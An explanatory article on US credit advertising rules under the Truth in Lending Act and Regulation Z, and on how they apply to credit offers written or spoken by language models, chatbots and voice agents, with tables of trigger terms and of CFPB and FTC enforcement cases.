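# Keeping AI-written credit offers within advertising law

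## What credit advertising law requires

Credit advertising law governs how businesses promote loans, credit cards and other borrowing to consumers. It limits what advertisers may claim about price and terms, and using particular words creates further duties. For instance, a lender that advertises the monthly payment on a car loan must also give the yearly cost and the full repayment terms. In the United States, the main statute is the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. The Act's detailed rules are in Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes along with an official commentary that includes many sample phrases. The United Kingdom and the European Union have their own rules.

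Lenders, car dealers and AI assistants now use language models, which are programs that generate text, to write and speak credit offers, meaning any statements that promote borrowing to consumers. Alignment techniques, which developers use to get a model to behave as they intend, have made these models far better at following instructions. It is less clear whether they have made the models reliable enough for credit advertising law, where compliance can depend on an eighth of a percentage point or on how close the word "introductory" is to a rate. Answering that question requires knowing the law in some detail.

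Congress found in the U.S. Code's *§ 1601. Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* that consumers who know what credit costs use it in a more informed way, which strengthens competition among lenders. The Act therefore aims at "meaningful disclosure of credit terms", so that people can compare offers. A lender can defeat that purpose even with a true number by quoting it in an unusual form, because consumers can't compare it with other lenders' numbers.

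### Finance charge, APR and the two kinds of credit

The *finance charge* is the cost of credit in dollars. It includes charges that the borrower pays, directly or indirectly, as a condition of getting the credit, but not anything a cash buyer would also pay. *§ 1026.4 Finance charge*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), lists interest, loan fees, mortgage broker fees and "points", an up-front fee that lenders set as a percentage of the loan. An application fee doesn't count if the lender charges it to every applicant, approved or not. A credit life insurance premium counts unless the cover is voluntary, the lender has disclosed this and the premium in writing, and the borrower has signed or initialled a request for it. Two loans with the same interest and fees can therefore have different finance charges because of paperwork that readers can't see in the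 advertisement.

The *annual percentage rate*, or APR, expresses the cost of credit as a yearly percentage. It is calculated from the amount and timing of what the borrower receives and pays, so an up-front fee that counts as a finance charge pushes the APR above the interest rate. The payment schedule alone can also push the APR above the quoted rate. For example, a one-year loan of $1,000 at "8% add-on" carries $80 of interest, with $1,080 due in twelve equal monthly payments. The borrower has the full $1,000 for only the first month, so the APR is about 14.5%. Some state laws let lenders quote add-on rates, but Regulation Z still requires the APR in advertisements.

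Under the eCFR's *§ 1026.22 Determination of annual percentage rate*, a closed-end APR is accurate if it is within one-eighth of a percentage point of the true figure, or one-quarter for loans with irregular features such as several advances. The CFPB's *§ 1026.14 Determination of annual percentage rate* sets the same one-eighth-point tolerance for open-end credit, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.14* allows rounding within that tolerance, so 14.33333% may appear as 14.3%. A lender also has a defence if the error came from a faulty calculation tool that it used in good faith, provided it promptly stops using the tool and notifies the CFPB in writing. Because that defence concerns calculation errors, it would be hard to apply to a program that was given the right rate but wrote a different one.

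*Open-end credit* is a revolving line such as a credit card or a home-equity line. The CFPB's *§ 1026.2 Definitions and rules of construction* requires that the lender expect repeated transactions, have the right to impose a finance charge from time to time on the unpaid balance, and generally make the credit available again as the borrower repays it. *Closed-end credit* is all other consumer credit, such as a car loan, an ordinary mortgage or furniture bought on instalments. A commitment to lend $10,000 in several advances is still closed-end if repaying part of it does not allow the borrower to borrow more. The total cost of a closed-end loan can be calculated in advance from its schedule, whereas the cost of a credit card depends on what the customer later borrows and repays. The two kinds therefore have different advertising rules, in section 1026.24 for closed-end credit and section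 1026.16 for open-end.

Both sections bind anyone who advertises consumer credit, home builders and shops included, and both cover commercial messages "in any medium". (Whether a chatbot's reply to one customer is such a message is a separate problem.)

### Terms that must exist

The first duty, for both kinds of credit, is to advertise specific terms only if the creditor actually offers or will offer them. The commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1026.24 Advertising* says that a creditor may not, for example, advertise "a very low annual percentage rate" that no customer could get at any time. A creditor may advertise an offer that lasts for a limited period or one that starts next month.

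A lender can break credit advertising law without meaning to. Allison Burns, a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a typical case in *Understanding Regulation Z's Advertising Requirements* (2021). A lender advertised a discounted minimum rate on a new home-equity line and meant to honour it, but staff set up the accounts wrongly and borrowers did not receive the rate. A proofreader would have found nothing wrong with the copy, because the breach was a mismatch between the copy and the lender's systems. Any check on AI-written copy faces the same difficulty.

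### Closed-end credit and its four triggers

An advertisement for closed-end credit that states a rate must state it as an APR. If the rate may rise after the borrower signs, the advertisement must say so. A simple annual interest rate may appear beside the APR, but not more conspicuously. Burns reports a mortgage mailing that broke this rule by printing the interest rate in larger type than the APR, although both were correctly labelled at the top of the page.

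Section 1026.24(d) lists four *trigger terms*, which are words or figures that require the advertiser to disclose more information, called *triggered disclosures*. For each term, the CFPB commentary gives examples of phrases that trigger these disclosures and phrases that don't.

| Trigger term | Triggers the disclosures | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or percentage of a downpayment (sales on credit only) | "Only 5% down" | "no downpayment" |
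| Number of payments or period of repayment | "48-month payment terms" | "take years to repay" |
| Amount of any payment | "$25 weekly" | "monthly payments to suit your needs" |
| Amount of any finance charge | "$500 total cost of credit" | "no closing costs" |

An ad that uses any one of the four trigger terms must state, so far as they apply to the loan, the amount or percentage of the downpayment, the terms of repayment over the full life of the loan, and the APR, with a warning if it may increase. An ad with "$25 weekly" and only the number of weeks still lacks the APR and any downpayment. The APR is not a trigger term for closed-end credit, so a lender may advertise "15% APR" without the other terms.

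A phrase can trigger disclosures without containing the trigger term if the term "may be readily determined" from the advertisement. With one step of arithmetic, a reader can work out a 20 percent downpayment from "80 percent financing available," the size of each payment from "$1,200 balance payable in 10 equal installments," and a $1,000 finance charge from "$50,000 mortgages, 2 points to the borrower." A program that searches copy for dollar signs or the word "down" would catch the second and third examples but miss the first.

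Advertisers have some choice in how they word the repayment terms. For example, "48 monthly payments of $27.83 per $1,000 borrowed" is enough, without a schedule of dates. But the terms must cover the whole loan, not just its most attractive part. The CFPB gives the example of a $300,000 mortgage over 30 years, with payments of $600 a month for six months, then $1,500 a month, then a final "balloon" payment of $30,000. An advertisement that mentions the $600 must also give the other payment level, how long each level lasts, and the amount and timing of the balloon payment, all close together and with equal prominence.

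Burns writes that examination data show banks under Federal Reserve supervision still struggle with the advertising rules, and that violations often occur on websites. One institution updated its site to show the current interest rate on a consumer loan without the APR. It also mentioned a repayment period of up to two years, apparently without noticing that this was a trigger term. Its outside auditor had already found a similar mistake on the page for another loan, but management corrected that page without checking the rest.

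### Open-end credit

For credit cards and other lines without a home as security, the trigger is any charge or rate term that the lender must disclose when it opens the account. The trade body America's Credit Unions, in *The Basics*, names the APR, transaction fees and the annual fee as examples. The CFPB's *§ 1026.16 Advertising* obliges an advertiser who uses such a term to state three things:

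- any minimum, fixed, transaction or similar charge that counts as a finance charge;
- the rate as an APR, with a notice if it is variable;
- any membership or participation fee.

Trigger terms here count whether they are stated "affirmatively or negatively", so "No annual membership fee" triggers the full set of disclosures. So does "12 percent Annual Percentage Rate", although the same statement about a car loan would trigger nothing. "No interest charges until May" is also a trigger. "Charge it - you won't be billed until May", which a copywriter would consider nearly synonymous, is not a trigger on its own because billing dates are not among the account-opening terms.

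Whether a claim about closing costs triggers further disclosures depends on the product. In an advertisement for an ordinary closed-end mortgage, "no closing costs" does not trigger them. In one for a home-equity line, "we waive closing costs" does, and the phrase is unlawful if the customer may have to pay any such cost, even a fee for recording the documents. "Low fees" does not trigger further disclosures. A writer, whether a person or an AI, who has learned the rule for only one of these products will misapply it to the other.

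Further rules cover temporary offers on cards and store credit. Wherever a written or electronic advertisement gives an introductory rate, the advertiser must put "introductory" or "intro" in immediate proximity to it, and must also state when a promotional rate ends and what rate follows. Under a deferred interest plan, a shop waives the interest if the customer clears the balance by a set date and otherwise charges it from the day of purchase. An advertiser of such a plan who writes "no interest" must add "if paid in full" and the period, as in "no interest if paid in full within 6 months", and must state the consequence of missing the date. An advertiser may call a rate "fixed" only if it will not rise during a period stated in the advertisement or, if none is stated, for as long as the plan is open. If an advertisement for credit to buy particular goods states a periodic payment, it must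 also state, with equal prominence, the total of the payments and the time they would take.

### Clear and conspicuous

Triggered disclosures must be *clear and conspicuous*, the legal standard for how noticeable and understandable they are. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.17 General disclosure requirements*, this generally means they must be in a "reasonably understandable form". The Bureau doesn't prescribe a type size or position for most advertisements. A price tag complies if the required terms are on both sides and the customer can access each side.

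For the riskier offers, the Bureau has specified what type size and placement meet the standard. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.16*, a disclosure is equally prominent if it is in the same type size as the promotional rate. It is close enough to the rate if it is in the same paragraph as the rate's first listing, but not if it is in a footnote. An advertiser who follows these rules does not need to argue about what readers would notice.

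Spoken advertisements for home-secured credit must give the disclosures at "a speed and volume sufficient for a consumer to hear and comprehend them". Instead of stating every disclosure, television and radio advertisers may give the APR information and a toll-free number for the rest. Telephone solicitations also count as advertisements, but this option covers only broadcasts.

### Deception, and two kinds of requirement

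A text can satisfy all of Regulation Z's disclosure rules and still be illegal, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act also prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 against most non-bank businesses, and since 2010 the CFPB has had a similar power over consumer finance companies, including banks. The FTC (2016) restated its test for deception, under which a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide.

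An advertisement for a personal loan might read, "Everyone approved! 48 monthly payments of $27.83 per $1,000 borrowed. 15% APR." The figures are consistent, and the advertisement includes all the disclosures they trigger. But if the lender turns down a third of its applicants, "Everyone approved" is false on a point that matters to anyone with poor credit, and adding more disclosures about the rate doesn't correct it. Omissions can also make an advertisement misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

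Lawyers call the APR requirement a rule and the deception test a standard. A checker can detect a breach of an *exact rule* from the text and the product data, for example when the APR is missing or half a point too low. A *broad standard*, such as "not misleading", requires a judgement about the overall impression. In a 1992 article, the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or an agency settles much of a standard's content afterwards, case by case. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that recur often. Credit advertising is one of these, especially when a machine can write thousands of offers a day.

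Regulation Z mixes exact rules with rules that call for judgement, sometimes within a single paragraph. In mortgage advertising, the CFPB bans calling a for-profit broker or lender a "counselor", and anyone who knows what the business is can check this. The same list bans misleading claims that a mortgage will eliminate debt. "Wipe-Out Personal Debts!" is banned and a legitimate statement that the loan may consolidate debts is allowed, but a new slogan somewhere between them calls for judgement. Exact rules can also be hard to check. Implied triggers have definite answers, but finding them takes inference, and checking the availability rule requires information outside the advertisement's text.

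Compelling a business to publish information raises a free-speech problem under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The Supreme Court has dealt with most of it by giving commercial speech weaker protection than political speech, and in *Central Hudson* (1980) it gave misleading commercial speech none. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court upheld the state's power to require the missing fact. It reasoned that commercial speech is protected largely because it informs consumers, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact is minimal. A state may therefore compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about the terms of the advertiser's own service if they reasonably relate to preventing deception and do not unduly burden the advertiser. An APR fits the description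 "purely factual and uncontroversial" very well. The Court applied the same reasoning to advertisements for debt relief in *Milavetz* (2010).

### How a language model writes an offer

A language model writes text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a figure such as 14.99 usually takes several. Developers train the model on a very large body of text by having it predict the next token, then adjusting its internal numbers, called *weights*, to make the actual next token more probable. When the trained model writes an advertisement, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

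A company that uses such a model as its *generator*, the model that writes or speaks the offer, has two common ways to steer it. The first is a *system prompt*, which is text the company places before the customer's or copywriter's request. It contains instructions and information, such as the brand's tone, today's rate sheet, and an order to give the APR whenever a payment appears. The system prompt affects the output only as part of the text on which each prediction depends, and the model's weights stay the same. The second is *fine-tuning*, which changes the weights through further training for a particular task. This training uses examples, such as a lender's past approved advertisements, or rewards for outputs that somebody has scored well. Developers fine-tune commercial models extensively before release, which is the main reason the models follow instructions.

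Both methods make compliant copy more likely, but neither makes the model look up the APR in the lender's product file. If the rate changed this morning and the system prompt contains yesterday's rate sheet, the model has no access to the new rate. Without a sheet, it can still produce a rate, because advertisements in its training data nearly always had a number after "APR". If the sheet lists several products, the model may take the figure from the wrong row. Current models can do the arithmetic behind an APR, so miscalculation is seldom the cause of a wrong figure, but correct arithmetic on the wrong fee or an old rate still gives a wrong answer. Humans make this kind of error too. Burns mentions a lender that used an April index rate to advertise a loan it made in December.

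An advertisement can break these rules and still read well. If the invented advertisement above said "14.5% APR" instead of "15% APR", its tone would still be right and it would still contain every required element, but the rate would be wrong by four times the legal tolerance.

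## Deciding which machine-written statements the rules cover

A lender's language model can produce many kinds of text, and Regulation Z applies different rules to them. For example, its advertising rules cover an APR of 6.9% on a web banner but not the same figure in a cost estimate for one customer. The lender has to sort the system's outputs by the rules that govern each before writing a prompt or a test.

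### The definition and its exclusions

The CFPB defines an advertisement as any "commercial message in any medium that promotes, directly or indirectly, a credit transaction". The Bureau's commentary narrows this to consumer credit, meaning borrowing mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so an offer of a business loan is outside. It describes the messages covered as ones that announce the availability of credit "generally to prospective customers". The Bureau also excludes:

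- direct personal contacts, such as follow-up letters, cost estimates for individual consumers, and anything spoken or written in negotiating a specific transaction;
- communications about an existing credit account, such as a promotion that encourages cardholders to use their card more;
- news articles, if the news medium controls their use;
- market research and educational material that does not solicit business;
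- material that goes only to businesses, and legally required notices that contain nothing beyond the required information.

Whether the rules cover a chatbot's statements depends mostly on the first exclusion, for "direct personal contacts". The Bureau does not define the phrase, and "personal" could describe either the sender (a human being) or the recipient (one particular customer). If it describes the sender, no program can make such a contact, and every chatbot reply that promotes consumer credit is an advertisement. The Bureau's examples favour the second reading, since a cost estimate concerns one customer's circumstances whoever prepares it. Even on that reading, though, a loan officer might have twenty such conversations a day, each a little different, while a chatbot can give the same sentence to twenty thousand people. At some point a repeated answer becomes a general announcement,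 but the commentary does not specify how many repetitions that takes.

### Banners, emails and chatbots

The rules clearly cover web banners, because the CFPB names Internet advertisements among its examples. Banners have little room for triggered disclosures, but the CFPB lets an electronic advertisement for closed-end credit collect its terms in one table. Any trigger term elsewhere in the advertisement must clearly direct the reader to the table, for example through a link. The table has to cover a representative range of loan amounts, up to those for the more commonly sold higher-priced goods. A model may therefore write "$299 a month" on a banner without the APR beside it, provided the link goes straight to a complete table. Someone still has to test the link, because checking only the banner's text would not reveal a broken one.

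Personalised emails are harder to sort. The Bureau counts letters as advertisements if a business sends them "as part of an organized solicitation". Suppose a lender has a model write 50,000 emails, each mentioning the recipient's name, present car and likely monthly payment. The emails fit the Bureau's description even though no two are the same, because the lender planned them as one campaign. If a recipient then writes back about financing a particular car, the model's reply looks like a follow-up letter, which the Bureau excludes, so the status of the messages can change partway through a thread.

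A single added sentence can turn a message to an existing customer into an advertisement. An email that encourages a cardholder to use the card on holiday is not an advertisement, because it concerns an existing account. But the Bureau gives a notice on a checking account statement that offers car loans at a stated APR as an example of an advertisement. A lender that tells its model to "mention any relevant offer" in routine service emails will therefore turn some of them into advertisements.

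Suppose a visitor to a lender's website asks its chatbot, "What would a car loan cost me?" The chatbot might ask for the price of the car, the down payment and the length of the loan, then work out a payment. That is a cost estimate for an individual consumer, and the advertising rules probably do not cover it. Or the chatbot might reply, "Car loans from $299 a month! Apply today", as it does to everyone who asks. That reply is hard to distinguish from a banner ad. Many real answers would give a figure for the individual customer, followed by a promotional line. If the chatbot's greeting mentions a loan rate before the visitor has asked anything, it is a general announcement.

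None of the Bureau's examples is a conversation with a program, so a cautious lender would treat any chatbot reply that promotes a loan and states a credit term as an advertisement. This makes some answers longer than necessary, but a customer who asks about a payment can probably also use the APR and the length of the loan. The lender also no longer has to classify each reply while the customer waits.

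### Rates spoken aloud

A *voice agent* is a program that converses in speech, usually by telephone. Which rules cover its statements depends largely on whether the customer asked what credit costs. The advertising rules govern its sales calls. If a customer asks, the CFPB's *§ 1026.26 Use of annual percentage rate in oral disclosures* limits the rates that the lender may give in a spoken answer.

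For open-end credit, the answer may give the APR and the periodic rate, which is the rate for one billing period. If fees make the exact APR impossible to know in advance, the lender must give the periodic rate multiplied by the number of periods in a year, which is 18% for a card that charges 1.5% a month. For closed-end credit, the answer may give the APR and a simple annual or periodic rate that applies to the unpaid balance. For the "8% add-on" loan described earlier, a voice agent may therefore quote the APR of about 14.5% but not the 8% add-on rate.

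A mortgage APR often depends on facts that are unknown at the time of the call, such as the exact loan amount, the fees and the mortgage insurance premiums. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.26* then requires the lender to state the APR for a comparable sample transaction, and allows it to add the contract interest rate or the points for the caller's own case. A voice agent can do this only if the lender has given it a sample transaction. An agent given only a sheet of contract rates is likely to quote one of them, which is unlawful without the sample APR.

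Regulation Z does not require a lender to quote rates orally, so the lender can avoid the problem by instructing the agent to decline and to send the figures in writing.

The differences between an answer and a sales call are small but exact. For closed-end credit they are:

| | Spoken answer to a customer's question | Telephone sales call |
|---|---|---|
| Simple annual rate | Allowed in addition to the APR | Allowed with the APR, but not more conspicuously |
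| Monthly rate on a loan secured by a home | Allowed in addition to the APR | Not allowed |
| Add-on rate | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Amount of a monthly payment | Triggers nothing under section 1026.26 | Triggers the downpayment, repayment terms and APR |
| APR not yet known | APR for a sample transaction | Terms may come from a labelled example of typical credit |

An agent could therefore lawfully describe a home-secured loan as "three quarters of a percent a month, 9 percent APR" if the customer asked, but break the law by using the same words in a sales call, even though neither statement would sound wrong to a listener.

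A customer who calls about a lost card may also be offered a personal loan. Under the Bureau's comment, information volunteered through oral solicitations "directed generally to prospective customers" may be advertising. An examiner would have to review many calls to work out whether human staff made such offers as a general policy, but could read a voice agent's system prompt. An instruction in the prompt to offer the loan to every caller would be good evidence that the solicitation was general, even though each customer heard it alone.

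Section 1026.26 applies only to speech. The underlying statute, *15 USC 1665a* (OpenJurist), addresses creditors "responding orally to any inquiry about the cost of credit". A typed estimate for one customer may therefore be neither an advertisement nor an oral answer, which would leave it outside both sets of rules. On that reading, section 1026.26 would stop a voice agent, but not a text chatbot, from quoting the 8% add-on rate. The ban on deceptive practices would still apply, and a lender that quoted 8% for a loan with an APR of 14.5% would have difficulty defending itself. Holding both systems to the oral rule is simpler.

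### Broadcast disclosures and voice agents

Radio and television advertisers may give the APR information and a toll-free number in place of the full disclosures. They must also tell the audience what the number is for, in words such as "for details about credit costs and terms". The option suits a thirty-second slot, which is too short for the full disclosures. A voice agent seems at first to have the same problem, since few people will listen to a full repayment schedule on the telephone.

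But the option does not extend to telephone calls, where there is less reason for it. Unlike a radio ad, a voice agent has no fixed time slot and can take questions. So a voice agent that mentions "$299 a month" on a sales call should state all the triggered disclosures itself.

The special rules on advertising rates and payments for home-secured loans exempt television and radio advertisements but not telephone calls. If a voice agent mentions the first of several payment levels on a sales call, it must give the others "with equal prominence and in close proximity". The Bureau explains how to meet that standard in terms of print, such as using the same type size or placing the other figures immediately next to, above or below the advertised one. For speech, there is only the general requirement that listeners can hear and comprehend the disclosures, which the Bureau applies to radio, television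 "or other medium". A lender can set the agent's speed and volume and have it state all the payment levels one after another. Whether this amounts to equal prominence is a matter of judgement, so the requirement is less exact for telephone calls than for print.

A voice agent might also answer the toll-free number in someone else's radio advertisement. When a recording answers, the Bureau wants the disclosures, or the option to hear them, to come early in the sequence so that callers do not miss them among other choices. An agent that opens with "How can I help you today?" and gives the terms only to callers who know what to ask for would serve callers much less well than the recording.

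### A recommendation from a general assistant

The last kind of output comes from a general assistant such as ChatGPT, when a user asks which credit card to get and the assistant names one. The assistant's operator is not a lender. Whether the answer is an advertisement depends mainly on whether it is a *commercial* message, which depends largely on whether a card issuer pays for it. If no issuer pays, the answer resembles educational material that does not solicit business. If an issuer pays for the mention, or pays a commission on each approved application, the answer promotes credit for commercial gain and looks much more like an advertisement. The operator could still argue that a reply to one user is a direct personal contact rather than an advertisement.

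The statement "This card has no annual fee" triggers further disclosures in an advertisement but not in independent advice. A checker needs more than the text to distinguish the two, so the operator would have to keep a record of who paid. Mixed arrangements are harder to classify. If an assistant earns commission on six cards but recommends a seventh that pays none, the definition does not settle whether that answer is commercial.

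*Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended the financial technology company Mercury far more often than licensed institutions in conversations about small-business banking. Regulation Z's advertising rules do not cover business banking, and frequent recommendations are not evidence that a company paid for them. But a similar pattern in consumer card recommendations would immediately raise the question of whether the card issuer had paid.

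Regulators in New York are already asking who pays when an AI assistant recommends a card or an account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026), published on December 7. The same day, Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) described a request for information that the state's Department of Financial Services had issued the week before. The Department asked financial firms, AI developers and other technology companies about AI agents that deal with consumers. Its questions cover the agents' uses, benefits and risks; their data and training; their actions and the controls on them; and cybersecurity. The Department has found that consumers already use agents to discover products and compare prices.

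The Department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, had signalled her interest in June at a Federal Reserve Bank of New York conference. Pizzolato (2026), in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, reports that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows. *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, a note from the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, connects her remarks to the question of who is responsible when an agent that arranges financing makes a mistake. The December request creates no new duties. Asrow said the responses would inform future policy, so for now an assistant's operator has to work from the old definition.

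### Whose advertisement it is

Once a lender or operator decides that an output is an advertisement, it must also determine who is responsible for it. A lender whose own chatbot omits the APR is clearly the advertiser, since it chose the tool and the message promotes its loans. A broker or dealer that runs its own model on a lender's rate sheet is also an advertiser, because the rules cover businesses that do not lend as well as those that do.

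The lender may also be responsible for the broker's text, depending partly on whether the broker is its agent. Regulation Z does little to settle that question. The CFPB's definition of a card issuer includes the issuer's agents, but the Bureau generally leaves the meaning of "agent" to contract and state law. It adds that a company does not become an agent merely by processing data for others. That comment is about issuing cards, not advertising them, but it suggests how a regulator might view a company that only supplies the model. Such a company is more like the maker of the lender's word processor than the lender's advertising agency, although its model, unlike a word processor, chooses the words.

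An advertisement for home-secured credit may not name the consumer's current lender unless it gives the advertiser's own name with equal prominence and clearly states that the advertiser has no association with that lender. This rule does not apply to advertisements sent by the current lender or on its behalf. A model that writes refinancing emails from customer data could easily break the rule. If the data include each homeowner's current lender, the model might well open an email with "Your Northfield Bank mortgage could cost less", which would be unlawful if a rival broker sent it without the two disclosures.

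### The protection for advertising media

A newspaper that prints a dealer's unlawful car loan advertisement is not liable for it under the Truth in Lending Act. Section 145 of the Act protects the owner and "personnel" of any medium that carries or spreads an advertisement, which the CFPB describes as freedom from civil liability. The CFPB's *Comment for 1013.7* notes that Congress gave media the same protection for consumer lease advertisements. The dealer remains liable, which is sensible because the dealer knows its own terms and the newspaper has no practical way to check them.

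An assistant that passes on credit offers also disseminates advertisements, so its operator might claim the protection of section 145. The wording supports that claim to some extent, because Congress did not limit the section to media that run an advertiser's copy unchanged. It also protected "personnel", which is broad enough to cover a radio presenter who gives a sponsor's message in her own words. The practical reason for the protection also applies, since an assistant that relays offers from fifty lenders is no better able than a newspaper to find out whether each lender will honour its rates.

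The argument against exempting the assistant's operator starts from the wording of section 145, which protects a medium's owners and personnel "as such", meaning in their capacity as the medium. Composing an advertisement is arguably a different activity from carrying one, and an advertisement that "appears in" a medium seems to be something the advertiser made beforehand. Suppose a lender supplies complete copy, with "$299 a month", the repayment terms and the APR, and the assistant shortens it to "$299 a month". The lender wrote nothing unlawful, so if the operator is exempt as a medium, there may be nobody to hold liable for the missing APR. The operator also cannot claim that it was unable to check the facts, because the assistant had the APR and left it out.

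Congress drew a similar line for websites in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects an online service from liability for information that somebody else provides, but not for information that the service helps to create or develop. Section 145 belongs to a separate statute, and a court could read it more generously, but the case against protection seems stronger where the assistant writes the offer. The protection fits well where the assistant displays the lender's own words in a labelled space. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it planned to label them and keep them separate from the answers, much as a newspaper does.

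The protection also covers only liability under the Truth in Lending Act, so an operator may still face a claim of deception under other laws. State attorneys general are using long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to police AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

### Platforms' own rules

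Platforms that carry credit advertisements also set their own conditions, whatever their legal liability. In July 2016 Google stopped accepting advertisements for personal loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans with an APR of 36% or more. These limits concern the loan, so they apply whether a person or a model wrote the advertisement. An advertisement for a 15% loan can meet them and still omit every disclosure that its wording triggers by law.

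In November 2023, while Meta was testing generative AI tools in its advertising software, it barred advertisers of credit and financial services from using them, along with advertisers in housing, employment, health and politics. The company said it first wanted to understand the risks in regulated industries and build suitable safeguards. The bar applied only to Meta's own tools, so a lender could still write its copy with another company's model and upload the result.

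## Learning from enforcement which errors matter

A lender can't test its model's advertisements equally hard for every possible mistake. Past enforcement cases help set priorities, because agencies usually quote the words they objected to and name the rule those words broke. The errors fall into five types: a missing disclosure, a false figure, a term the customer can't get, a misleading impression, and a statement that discourages people of a particular race or age, for example, from applying.

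Most cases end in a *consent order*, a settlement in which a company takes on new duties and often pays money, usually without admitting wrongdoing. So most of the facts below are findings or allegations that no court has tested.

### Mortgage mailers to veterans

After the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) raised concerns about advertising for the home loans it guarantees, the CFPB settled in 2020 with nine mortgage companies over letters promoting those loans. The penalties totaled more than $4.4 million, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Settles with Ninth Mortgage Company*. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2020) against Sovereign Lending Group, a California lender and broker, is especially useful because it matches the wording of each letter to the rule that wording broke.

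| Words advertised | Recipients | What was wrong | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75% interest, 3.5% APR | 87,000 | The true APR was above 3.75% | False figure |
| 360 payments, $923 a month for the first five years | 19,600 | No payment amounts for years 6 to 30 | Missing disclosure |
| "Low FICO Score OK" | 4,300 | The offer assumed a credit score of at least 740 | Unavailable term |
| "New FIXED Rate" | 19,600 | The rate was variable | Misleading impression |
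| "$27,909 CASH-OUT FOR ONLY $113.94 PER MONTH!" | 87,000 | The borrower had to refinance the whole mortgage, with a larger total payment | Misleading impression |

The APR was too low because Sovereign left out discount points, origination fees and the higher rate that would apply after five years. The error was more than a quarter of a percentage point, the wider of Regulation Z's two tolerances.

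Sovereign's letters said "Low FICO Score OK," referring to a widely used credit score, but fine print on the back set a minimum score of 740 for the advertised loan. Sovereign had aimed the letters at people with scores of 560 to 750, so most of them probably could not get that loan. A careful reader could have spotted the contradiction in the letter. Without the fine print, a checker would have needed the text, the rate sheet and the mailing list.

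The "fixed" error was easier to check than one might expect from its label. Regulation Z requires a phrase such as "Adjustable-Rate Mortgage" to appear before the first use of "fixed" in an advertisement for a variable-rate mortgage, and to be at least as conspicuous. A simple program can check the order of the words, but not how conspicuous they are.

Other letters looked like government notices. Some were on light green paper resembling the VA's certificates, and one campaign to 236,900 people carried a false banner about late payments. Sovereign also named recipients' current lenders without the two required disclosures, as the broker's refinancing email did in the earlier example.

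Sovereign paid a $460,000 penalty, according to the CFPB's *Sovereign Lending Group, Inc*. Prime Choice Funding paid $645,000 over its own VA mortgage advertising, Consumer Finance Monitor (2020) reported. Low VA Rates paid the largest penalty that year, $1.8 million, and had to appoint an official to review each mortgage advertisement before use. The Bureau banned Sovereign from using a list of phrases, including "Eligibility notice" and "VA specialist". It allowed "prequalified" only if the company had assessed the individual recipient and kept a record of the assessment.

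### Missing disclosures

Until at least 2015, the online lender LendUp ran banner advertisements on Facebook and beside search results. The banners had "slider bars" that let people try different loan amounts and repayment periods, but they gave no APR. In its *Consent Order* (2016), the CFPB treated the banners as containing trigger terms, even though the person moving the slider chose the figures. A chatbot that asks for an amount and a term, then shows a payment, works in much the same way. If its reply counts as an advertisement, the customer's choice of amount and term is unlikely to excuse a missing APR.

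LendUp had to refund about $1.83 million to more than 50,000 people and pay a $1.8 million penalty, according to the CFPB. The case also covered undisclosed fees, false claims about building credit and errors in loan contracts, so those sums were not for a missing APR alone.

One of the few court rulings on the subject shows that a missing disclosure is easier to prove than deception. In 2018 the FTC sued Tate's Auto, a group of dealerships in Arizona and New Mexico, under the Truth in Lending Act and the FTC Act. Several advertisements stated a down payment but left out all the other required terms. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the judge ruled for the FTC on the missing disclosures without a trial but declined to do so on deception because the advertisements seemed ambiguous. In 2021 the FTC announced that one owner had agreed to pay $450,000 in a settlement that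 also covered allegations that the dealers had falsified customers' incomes on loan applications.

### Fine print in car advertisements

In January 2014 the FTC announced Operation Steer Clear, a set of cases against ten car dealers. Only five of the ten faced claims under Regulation Z. Two of the others had advertised prices that were $5,000 too low, and the remaining three cases concerned leases, which have their own disclosure statute.

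Paramount Kia was one of the five, and the FTC reproduced its advertisement. The FTC (2014) brought a similar case against Trophy Nissan, near Dallas, that December. That month it also announced actions against Billion Auto and Ramey Motors for breaking orders they had accepted in 2012. In 2016 the FTC said that Southwest Kia, which had settled in Steer Clear, had broken its order too. In 2017 it charged Cowboy Toyota over advertisements in a Spanish-language newspaper.

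| Dealer | Words advertised | Actual terms | Law or order cited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paramount Kia | "zero $ down. $99/mo" | Low payments were temporary, then rose by several hundred dollars | FTC Act, Truth in Lending Act | Order on future advertising |
| Trophy Nissan | A way out of a current loan or lease for $1 | The old balance went into the new loan | FTC Act, Truth in Lending Act | Order on future advertising |
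| Billion Auto | "LEASE FOR $179 MO." | Only for repeat customers who were in the military or veterans, with $2,000 and the first payment due | 2012 order | $360,000 |
| Ramey Motors | "$27,989 or $389 per month" | $2,000 down, 75 months at 3.99% APR | 2012 order, Truth in Lending Act | $80,000 |
| Southwest Kia | A new car for $179 a month | $1,999 up front and $8,271 after 38 months | 2014 order | $85,000 |
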